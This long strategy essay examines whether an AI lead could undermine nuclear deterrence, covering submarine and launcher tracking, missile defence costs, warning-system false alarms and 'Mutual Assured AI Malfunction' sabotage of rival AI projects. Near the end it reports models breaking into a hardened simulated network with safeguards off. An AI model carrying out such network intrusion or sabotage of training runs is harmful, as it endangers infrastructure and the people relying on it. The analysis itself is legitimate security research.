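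The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), quotes Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, making a similar point about armed forces. He compared AI to a feast and said that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." AI that could run factories and plan logistics on its own would shorten these delays, but governments would still have to decide to let it do the work.

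### Defeat without a decisive step

The leading state might also try to weaken a nuclear rival gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the United States could do this to China over Taiwan. It would build an overwhelming conventional advantage in small steps, use propaganda to convince Chinese elites that a war would be unwinnable, and slow China's industry with attacks, each of which it could deny. Each success would widen its lead and make the next step easier.

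Dividing a demand into small pieces does not by itself change which side is more determined. Suppose the stronger state splits the overthrow of a ruler into 100 equal steps. If the ruler would accept a 95% risk of nuclear war to keep everything, the ruler should accept a risk of about 0.95% to prevent one step. If the stronger state would accept a 1% risk to achieve the whole overthrow, it should accept only 0.01% to achieve one step. The gradual approach works only if the ruler fails to see where the steps lead, cannot tell who is responsible, or has no practical way to create a small nuclear risk in response.

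Persuasion could keep a leader from seeing where an attacker's steps lead. According to the essay, superhuman AI will probably be very effective at persuading people without their own AI, but much less effective against a leader whose own trusted systems check what he hears. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could make most of a population believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. But division may be enough for an attacker that wants a government to do nothing, because it can succeed by keeping the government's factions arguing.

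Officials and officers may be better targets than the public because they have less to lose than the ruler. An AI system could identify the doubters among them and make each one a convincing private offer of money and amnesty, which could weaken the ruler without any visible attack. He could use his own AI to watch them for disloyalty, so the outcome is hard to predict. Fearon also considers AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders so that nobody would order the launch of its surviving missiles. He admits that he isn't sure what anyone could do about it.

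Infrastructure sabotage gets harder to hide the longer it continues. Suppose a country's power stations break down at random about once a month, and covert attacks raise the rate to two. A ruler who at first thinks sabotage and bad luck are equally likely should put the chance of sabotage at only 60% after two breakdowns in the first month. After a year at the same rate, he should be about 99% sure. He would still have to work out who was responsible, but if one country had a huge AI lead, that would narrow the list of suspects.

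In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues still listed several questions as open, including how far AI would lower the cost of cyberattacks and what would let it outperform humans at strategy and negotiation. Greater skill at breaking into networks would make sabotage easier, but it would not help the attacker judge how much damage a ruler would tolerate.

Economic exclusion needs no secrecy. The leading state can refuse to sell a rival its best AI, chips and medicines, and pay other countries to do the same. The essay's author expects this pressure to work eventually against Russia, which has a vast arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, and cites the Soviet Union as a precedent. American wealth sustained an arms race that strained the Soviet economy and contributed to the country's collapse.

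The Soviet Union is the best evidence that a nuclear power can be defeated without a war. It had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991, yet the Communist Party lost power and Moscow lost control of the other 14 republics. But the planned economy was failing anyway, nationalist movements were growing, and Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to use enough force to stop them. Washington did not control the outcome either. In August 1991, President George H. W. Bush was still warning Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". North Korea was much poorer, but its regime survived a famine in the same decade. Economic decline can make a regime more likely to fall, but it does not let an outsider decide when it falls or what replaces it.

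### Attaching nuclear risk to slow harm

Fearon argues that a state can respond to such methods, as to any other coercion, by raising the risk of nuclear war, or even with limited nuclear use, if the matter is important enough. Without waiting for an invasion, it can put launchers on alert, test a weapon or announce that a certain kind of pressure might lead to nuclear war. Pakistan has done something like the last of these. General Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use included economic strangulation and large-scale subversion.

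Such a threat is hard to carry out when the harm is gradual. When India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, it lacked the dams to hold back much of the water at once. Any serious harm would build up over years, and there would be no single day when Pakistan would clearly be better off starting a nuclear crisis.

Suppose a ruler would lose 950 units of value from 20 years of exclusion, or about 4 a month, and 1,000 from a nuclear war. He should accept a nuclear risk of up to about 0.4% to avoid one more month of exclusion, and up to 95% to end it for good. The higher figure applies only if a single crisis could end the exclusion permanently, and it might not, because the stronger state could promise to stop and then quietly resume.

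The lagging state also loses the advantage of wanting only to be left alone. To resist exclusion, it has to demand something, such as access to chips or markets, so it faces all the difficulties of compellence.

Doubt about who is responsible for an attack further weakens the threat. Karl Mueller, writing about attacks on AI projects in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, is certain that some subtle, limited or ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. But he thinks that even the target may not know in advance where the threshold lies. Announcing an exact threshold would make the threat more believable, but would also show the attacker how far it could safely go.

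This uncertainty is dangerous for the attacker too. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a leader may absorb a great deal of pain and then react violently to a minor insult. If a campaign takes 1,000 steps and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of provoking nuclear use, the total risk is about 9.5%, far more than the 0.8% the stronger state would accept in the starting case. Moving slowly therefore doesn't necessarily make a campaign safe.

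### Survival at home and influence abroad

A state can be safe from invasion and still lose most of its influence. Goldstein and Salib give the example of the United States losing the AI race to China. It could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and so would lose "the power to police the globe."

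The loss could be much greater if one economy outgrew all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could gain such a lead through growth alone, without attacking anyone.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, so growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought's simplest version of this is

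Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. With k = 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts by growing at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 at 1%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 50, so it has to break down before then, but the leader could be far ahead by that time.

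Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because the others could combine into a larger economy. To do so, a country would need more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If AI raised the ratio of American output to everyone else's by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

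Copying is a more serious obstacle. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI would also be most profitable when it worked with factories and workers abroad. For example, it might show a German manufacturer how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Preventing copying would take a very large and well-coordinated effort. Forethought thinks a group of allies would most likely try it against authoritarian countries, by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

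Estimates of how fast a gap might open vary widely. In a RAND model covering 2025 to 2045, an economy that embraces AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If its rival went without them, the ratio between the two economies would roughly double in 20 years. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions about how strongly AI progress, AI use and hardware investment reinforce one another. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could respond.

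Those percentages are not probabilities, because many of the assumed ranges are guesses. In 96% of the hundredfold cases, AI progress also sped up further AI progress, which may not happen. Sytsma adds that such an economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce. Korea supports his point, since the allies' lead over the North is already almost ten times larger than in his extreme case and Kim is still in power. But Kim has almost no influence over how the rest of the world trades or what technology it develops.

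Space could make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would control far more energy than anyone could produce on Earth. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked or blockaded it. The leader's own nuclear weapons would discourage such attacks and blockades. Few people would believe a lagging government that threatened nuclear war to stop the leader from building solar collectors in space.

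Losing influence could eventually threaten the rival's survival, because the leader could spend its wealth on ways to find and destroy the rival's missiles. The rival therefore has good reason to resist early. In Sytsma's simulations with self-reinforcing AI progress, even strong measures to slow the leader prevented a hundredfold gap only about 12% of the time if they began once the gap was fivefold, and about 25% of the time if they began earlier. But a threat to start a nuclear war at that earlier stage is hard to believe, because most of the harm is still only predicted.

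## Whether AI could take away the ability to retaliate

A state far behind in AI can still deter invasion as long as it can retaliate. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June 2026 that a large AI lead could remove that protection. The main obstacle to a disarming first strike, in Pimpale's view, has always been that no state could afford enough sensors, weapons and interceptors. The leading state could afford them if AI made engineering work cheap enough.

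James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even a superintelligent system could make a disarming strike reliable. The strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody can test together, and a rival would have "many, many options" for spoiling it, even without advanced AI of its own. Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist, who concludes in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI is unlikely to make such a strike possible.

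In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale considers a disarming strike between 2032 and 2038 and thinks only the United States or China could attempt one. The most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. The attacker would have to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else within minutes.

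### Submarines

AI could help submarine hunters pick out a submarine's faint machinery noise from the background noise of the sea. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies expected to expose submarines and found that only this one could improve detection. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

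Pimpale expects more from satellites. In certain conditions, a moving submarine leaves a surface wake that radar can detect from space. In clear weather, some lasers could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. A satellite would locate the submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it from there.

Any search of a whole ocean produces false alarms. Suppose satellites check a million patches of sea a day and one patch hides a submarine. If the software wrongly flags one empty patch in 10,000, the hunters get about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real detection. AI that made one-hundredth as many mistakes would reduce the false alarms to about one a day.

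Better software can't recover information that never reached the sensor. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that background noise and sound transmission in the ocean both fluctuate, so equipment set to catch fainter signals also raises more false alarms. He finds that the distances at which submarines can be heard seem to be shrinking despite better sonar, because submarines keep getting quieter. A navy can also jam the hunters' sensors or send out decoys that sound like submarines.

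Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that small underwater drones carry little power and can't easily communicate, which makes it hard for them to follow a submarine in real time. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would also have to improve.

Stefanick mainly argues that the same technology protects submarines better than it threatens them. A state can install and maintain sensors near its own coast much more easily than a distant enemy can. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in nearby seas, where mines, aircraft and attack submarines can threaten an enemy hunting them. The United States had 50 attack submarines for such hunts in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.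 Fearon relays a more unusual precaution, putting them in large lakes such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China.

Protected seas are smaller than oceans, though, and the Soviet submarines that hid in them during the Cold War were less safe than their commanders believed. Stefanick is also writing about three great powers, whereas North Korea could not keep the US Navy out of an area of sea, so moving its missiles onto submarines might not make them safer. And if AI compresses several decades of research into a few years, a forecast based on the usual pace of naval technology could be wrong.

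### Mobile launchers

Hunting for trucks requires frequent pictures and a way to examine them, and both are getting cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a company whose 21 satellites, costing less than $5 million each, photograph a chosen place six times a day on average. The company plans to raise that to as many as 30. If the passes are evenly spaced, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 160 kilometres between one pass and the next at six passes a day, but only 32 kilometres at 30. Human analysts could not examine so many images of a whole country in time, but AI might.

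In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a 2023 talk at Stanford, MacDonald argued that most such assessments implicitly assume that missile crews operate badly. He modelled how several kinds of sensor, including radar satellites, could together track launchers, and found that simple changes in how crews operate were enough to keep the missiles survivable. For example, a crew that knows when a satellite will pass can wait in a tunnel. With enough satellites, there would be no gaps in coverage, and crews would have to rely more on cover, jamming and dummy trucks. MacDonald thought technical countermeasures, some already in use, could keep the missiles survivable into the near future.

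A launcher can also drive away before a weapon arrives, though an attacker with thousands of warheads can partly offset this by hitting every place it might have reached. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) therefore doubted that China's DF-31 missiles were sure to survive an American nuclear attack, although he thought fairly simple measures could defeat a planned American radar system. He concluded that neither government could be completely confident.

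Dummy trucks help in a similar way. If a state adds 270 convincing dummies to its 30 launchers, an attacker that can't tell them apart needs ten times as many weapons. But if the attacker has that many, and each destroys its target 95% of the time, one or two real launchers survive, the same as without the dummies. The dummies would therefore protect the force only as long as the attacker couldn't afford to hit every target, and Pimpale expects AI to make weapons cheaper.

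Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 is some evidence that an attacker can find and destroy a rival's missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Iran's first two waves of retaliation included 150 ballistic missiles and the next waves only tens, while Israel destroyed launchers and storage sites. However, Israel had days to do this and could survive the missiles that Iran fired in the meantime, which an attacker could not do if the missiles were nuclear.

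### How far Geist's limit reaches

An attacker would want to combine every radar image, photograph and intercepted signal into one picture of where each launcher is. According to Fearon, Geist argues that perhaps no computer could do this well enough for a disarming strike, however intelligent the AI running on it.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which sightings are of the same truck. If two images taken an hour apart each show ten identical trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them up. With 30 trucks there are about 2.7 × 10³². Computers can find the best match between two images without trying every possibility. But with three or more sets of sightings, nobody knows a method for solving the general problem that stays fast as the numbers grow, and most computer scientists think none exists. Fearon writes that the attacker's problem might be intractable even for a quantum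 computer, and that the defender can use decoys to make it as hard as it likes.

This kind of result applies to the hardest cases and to exact answers. In practice, roads and speed limits rule out most of the possible matches, and a good approximation may be enough for an attacker. An attacker with enough weapons can bomb all ten trucks without working out which is which. The problem hardly arises if the launchers are in their garrisons, as they would be in the peacetime attack that Pimpale describes.

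Missing information is a firmer limit. Suppose two identical trucks enter a tunnel and only one carries a missile. When they come out, no photograph shows which one has it, so no amount of computing can find the answer in the images. An attacker would need another source, such as a sensor hidden in the tunnel or an informer among the crews. Geist's argument is therefore strong for a force moving among many decoys and weak for one that rarely leaves its base. Missing information also reduces an attacker's certainty more than his chance of getting lucky.

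### Missile defence and the cost of an interceptor

Pimpale compares the cost of adding a weapon with the rival's cost of neutralising it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defending state runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost less than building one.

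That is a hundredfold cut. Pimpale forecasts about a tenfold cut, which would only bring the two prices level, and the article's evidence supports a smaller one. It comes from the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28–48% of spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and making and launching the products 31–51%. If AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, it would also have to remove roughly 70–80% of the cost of production, which includes welding and materials. Pimpale answers that some components are expensive mainly because companies make so few of them. A device that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Mass production could reduce such prices a great deal, but that saving is not specific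 to AI.

Even if the cost of engaging each object fell to $100,000, the rival could put 20 convincing decoys on its missile. The shield would then have to engage 21 objects at a cost of $2.1 million, and the missile would again cost less than the defense against it.

| Case | Rival spends | Leading state spends on interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 million | $10 million |
| After AI cuts the price | $1 million | $100,000 |
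| The same, with 20 decoys | $1 million plus decoys | $2.1 million |
| The same, firing four interceptors at each object | $1 million plus decoys | $8.4 million |
| 20 decoys per missile, but only one missile in 20 survives to launch | $20 million plus decoys | $2.1 million |

The rival has to assume that its decoys will fool sensors it has never seen, and that each decoy will cost less than $55,000, or it will spend more than the leading state. The leading state has to assume that one interceptor will hit each object, or buy several per object. AI might get better at telling a warhead from a balloon, but the leading state would be relying on an ability it had never used against the rival's real decoys. Fetter and Sankaran (2022), in *Defending the United States*, noted that the American system had not been shown to defeat countermeasures that are far easier to build than the missiles themselves.

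In the last row, decoys don't protect the 19 missiles the attacker destroys on the ground. The rival has paid for 20 missiles to launch one, so the cost comparison again favours the leading state unless the strike costs more than about $18 million. Missile defence is therefore much more valuable to a state that strikes first, provided the strike works as well as planned.

Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoys by hitting missiles earlier, but they would be expensive. Grego and her colleagues found for the American Physical Society that stopping one Hwasong-18 would take 1,600 interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, that is $160 million to stop a $1 million missile. Pimpale suggests a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors, which by the same ratio could stop about 60 missiles launched together.

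A rival can also make such a constellation more expensive by building missiles that burn faster. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains that the constellation's size depends heavily on how long the target's engines burn, with shorter burns requiring more interceptors. The satellites also gradually fall out of orbit and need replacing, and FPRI thinks Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. A poorer state could avoid the shield by smuggling a bomb into a port. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get large volumes past determined governments, and that Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo, partly because of American missile defences.

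### Command and control

AI that finds flaws in software could help an attacker get into the networks that carry launch orders and warnings. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system completely, but might confuse it, slow it down or make its operators doubt what they see. Even a short delay might keep leaders from responding in time. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and he estimates that a country's leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response.

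An intruder needs a human agent or a tampered part to reach a computer that has no connection to any outside network. Fearon thinks a threatened state would isolate its nuclear systems more thoroughly and protect its radio messages with random codes printed on paper. If each code is truly random, the same length as the message and never reused, no amount of calculation can break it. An attacker can still jam the signal or steal the paper.

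Fetter and Sankaran expect some technology to help the defender. Hundreds of small warning and communication satellites are much harder to knock out than a few large ones. A less advanced state that can't launch that many can bury cables or send couriers. It can also let distant officers fire without an order, as North Korea seems to have planned, though this risks a mistaken launch.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

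No one can practise the whole attack on a rival's nuclear forces, because the first realistic test would be the war. If the attack has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99.9% chance of success, the whole attack works about 37% of the time. Raising each step to 99.999% raises the overall chance to 99%, but planners would need an enormous number of trials to confirm that each step was that reliable.

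In the threshold model's starting case, the stronger state accepts a 0.8% risk of nuclear retaliation. To be 95% sure that the risk of failure was below that, its leader would want to see about 375 complete rehearsals without a failure, but he would not have seen even one rehearsal.

If he instead asked an AI system, and it put the chance of failure at 0.5%, he would still have to decide how far to trust that estimate. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that it rests on a serious mistake, in which case the attack would fail half the time. His overall risk is then about 5.5%, nearly seven times what he would accept. Fearon makes the same point about forecasts in general. Without real cases to check them against, it is very hard to tell a better forecast from a misleading one. An AI system that had been right about many smaller operations would deserve more trust, but those operations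 would not have tested how a nuclear-armed government behaves when it thinks it is about to lose everything.

Uncertainty doesn't always restrain people. Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 with a plan untried in war because they thought waiting was worse. The leading state may also not need to attack. Pimpale suggests that it could display its new weapons and rely on the rival to give in. The rival can't rehearse its retaliation either, so its leader would have to guess how many of his missiles would survive.

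### How fast each side can move

Almost every measure in this contest has a countermeasure, so the outcome depends on which side gets there first. A window of vulnerability is a period when an attacker's new capability works and the rival's answer isn't ready. Suppose the capability works after A years, the rival notices the effort after N years, and its answer then takes D years to put in place. The window lasts N + D − A years, or doesn't open at all if that number is zero or less. With invented figures:

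| What the leading state does | A | N | D | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds interceptors in orbit at a normal pace | 6 | 1 | 4 | None |
| Builds them twice as fast with AI | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 years |
| Gets better at analysing images it already collects | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 years |

Building faster gives the leading state a period in which it could take away its rival's ability to retaliate only if the rival can't speed up too. Pimpale thinks the leader would also answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next, and estimates that the leader could escape deterrence within two to five years of getting a large enough AI lead. The leader still has the harder task, because it has to defeat all of the rival's precautions at once.

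Large projects are also slow for reasons that have little to do with research. Fetter and Sankaran report that the world put about 2,800 satellites into orbit in 2023. At that rate, launching Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would take about 36 years. At ten times that rate, it would still take between three and four years, and rivals could watch the deployment through telescopes. Pimpale suggests, however, that an attacker could disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centres. He also accepts that AI would stop speeding up weapons research once the work had to wait for experiments.

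Better analysis of existing data is harder to notice. A government's software could become able to recognise launchers in photographs it has been collecting for years, and a rival would see no change. The US Navy had a similar advantage when it followed Soviet submarines without their commanders knowing. To protect itself against gains it cannot see, a rival would have to assume the worst, moving launchers often and building decoys before it had any evidence that it needed to. A poor country may not want to pay for that year after year.

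Specialists on nuclear forces mostly expect states to preserve their ability to retaliate despite rivals' efforts to take it away. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser 2025) introduces studies of launchers, submarines, command systems and missile defence, which together suggest that American prospects for limiting damage in a nuclear war are "poor and declining". This judgement concerns war with major powers. The United States has a much better chance against a state with 30 launchers, and even without a revolution in AI, it could gain a few months in which it could take away that state's ability to retaliate.

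A state that gains the ability to disarm a rival won't necessarily use it. Pimpale notes that the United States briefly had that ability against the Soviet Union in the 1950s and didn't attack.

### What the AI results of 2026 add

Recent progress makes Pimpale's dates for AI itself look late. He expected systems that could automate much software and design work in the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. If that is right, the research behind a disarming strike could begin much earlier than he assumed.

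There is less evidence that the rest of the work has accelerated. *AI in Science*, published by Codreanu and colleagues in September 2026, surveyed 637 American and British scientists about AI. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. If weapons research is similar, engineers will have more designs than they can test. That would delay new interceptors more than new image-analysis software, and so favour the kind of advantage that a rival would find hardest to see.

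On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an attacker could afford very many attempts.

The network had been hardened, which makes the result more worrying than a successful attack on a poorly secured one. But it was an ordinary business network that nobody was defending at the time, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The test did not show that AI can cross an air gap, forge a launch order or keep a hidden foothold for years until the few minutes when it is needed. It is better evidence of a threat to the contractors who build nuclear systems and the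 ground stations that serve satellites, which have more connections to the outside world.

Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. They did not name the methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The Record reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to those standards.

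It's unclear from the statement whether any country's nuclear forces use the affected methods. Even if some do, being able to read a message doesn't mean being able to stop it, and a properly used paper code would be as safe as before. A nervous rival may worry more about who learned of the discovery first. Two companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models and told the American government before the public. A government in Moscow or Beijing could reasonably wonder what else the companies have found. But the two companies made the discovery independently, which suggests that such leads may be short.

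### When the fear is mistaken

A government that believes it is about to lose its ability to retaliate may act on that belief whether or not it is true. In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders think AI can do, rather than what it can actually do, decides whether they attack. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it must strike first. The threatened state could strike before its rival had built anything, because it would want to act while it still could.

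Most of the safer responses, such as building new submarines and silos or negotiating arms control, take years. Within a day or two, a frightened leader can put missiles on alert, let officers fire without orders, or plan to launch on warning of an attack, but each of these steps makes accidental war more likely. The leader could also try to sabotage the rival's AI projects, which is the idea behind a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

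Horowitz argues that how dangerously a state uses AI in its nuclear forces will depend largely on how confident it is that it could retaliate. A confident state has little reason to hand a warning system over to software that might fail. But a state that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war might do so to save time, and he says North Korea and Pakistan could be more tempted.

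In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that someone in Petrov's place might trust a more impressive machine. Experiments have found that people with a very reliable automated aid can do worse at monitoring than people without one, because they miss events the aid fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. An AI warning system would also have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones.

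Even an excellent warning system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose real surprise attacks happen once in 1,000 years, and the system detects 99% of them but raises a false alarm once every ten years. Then only about one alarm in 100 is real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about one in 11 is real, so a leader who launches on warning would still start a nuclear war by mistake about ten times out of 11. In a crisis, the leader would think an attack much more likely, so the same alarm would be harder to dismiss.

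Horowitz doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. Armed forces want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of them, and software that recognises a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. He expects the greatest danger in the early years of a technology, when people trust it more than they should. Faster progress could shorten that period and make warning systems safer, but it could also make launchers and submarines easier to track. The leading state can also overestimate its own abilities. Fetter and Sankaran warn that governments that ignore the limits of new technology may end up with false confidence, according to a summary by CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where they work.

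Agreements could reduce the fear. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and Horowitz suggests that other nuclear states make the same commitment. He adds that the states least sure of their deterrent would be the least willing to sign, because they might most want an automatic response.

Pimpale doubts that a state with a large AI lead would accept limits, since only its rival would benefit. This seems too pessimistic, because the leading state is also safer if its rival's missiles aren't on hair-trigger alert. Checking that both sides comply is the harder problem. A treaty could limit interceptors in orbit, which anyone could count, but it could hardly stop a government from getting better at analyzing the photographs it already has.

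## Threats other than nuclear ones between AI-empowered actors

Other threats could protect an actor whose main power is AI, as nuclear weapons protect Kim Jong Un, if they met similar conditions. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work between great powers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI work, has a similar checklist. The two lists boil down to five conditions, and North Korea largely meets them:

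| Condition | How North Korea meets it |
|---|---|
| The damage would outweigh the prize | Losing one city would probably outweigh anything Washington could win |
| The means of retaliation survive an attack | Some launchers probably would |
| The target knows who is threatening it | Kim makes his threats openly, and satellites can trace a missile to its launch site |
| Both sides can see the line | An invasion is unmistakable, though a limited air strike is not |
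| The target has something to lose and can choose | A president can call off an attack to save American cities |

### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It would work roughly like this:

1. States spy on each other's AI projects. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human researchers.
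2. A state that sees one concludes that its rival may soon dominate it, or may lose control of an AI that endangers everyone.
3. It warns the rival and begins covert sabotage, for example by corrupting a training run.
4. If the rival continues, it moves on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and power plants, and eventually to targets unrelated to AI.
5. A rival that expects all this either doesn't start or agrees to inspections.

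Kim threatens to make an invader suffer even if the invasion succeeds, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, the threat to make a rival's project fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation. It argues that MAIM therefore doesn't require a force that can survive an attack, and that the saboteur doesn't have to be known, because a project that is likely to fail is unattractive regardless of who sabotages it.

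Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less convincing, since even the 2026 war left Iran close to a bomb. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

To deter a state, denial has to work far more reliably than punishment. Suppose dominance is worth 1,000 to the state and the project to achieve it costs 10. If sabotage only makes the project fail, the state should race unless sabotage is at least 99% likely to work. If successful sabotage also inflicted damage of 1,000, a chance of about 50% would be enough to deter the state.

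MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close to 99%. Developers track a model's performance closely and can return to a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. To deter a determined rival, a state would probably have to threaten punishment as well, which is more likely to start a war.

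Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it stops nobody. A rival would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. That is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter one.

### Whether a state could see the danger in time

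Automated research is a poor red line because AI takes over the work gradually, and no single month's progress looks like grounds for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. But taking down a power grid is a deliberate act, while a company could automate the last tenth of its research without its own government noticing, let alone a foreign one.

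They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, while MIRI notes that others find a much faster process plausible. If spies and leaders together need four months to notice the recursion and decide what to do, saboteurs would have two months to act against a six-month recursion and no time to act against a six-week one.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and many AI developers with a strong model built comparatively cheaply. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a project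 can often steal from it.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to act when a rival crosses a line unless it can tell that the line has been crossed, and it needs inspections to tell. The state could use a different threat to make its rival admit inspectors, but that would be blackmail, which states tend to resist.

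### Hidden computers and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state could train AI underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that today's largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily, and that protecting them would slow a project down. That probably holds for now. But a state that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to pay for protection, so threatening sabotage could gradually make data centres less vulnerable and the threat less effective.

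Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Under MAD, or mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could gain by striking first, but under MAIM each side would constantly be deciding whether it had to.

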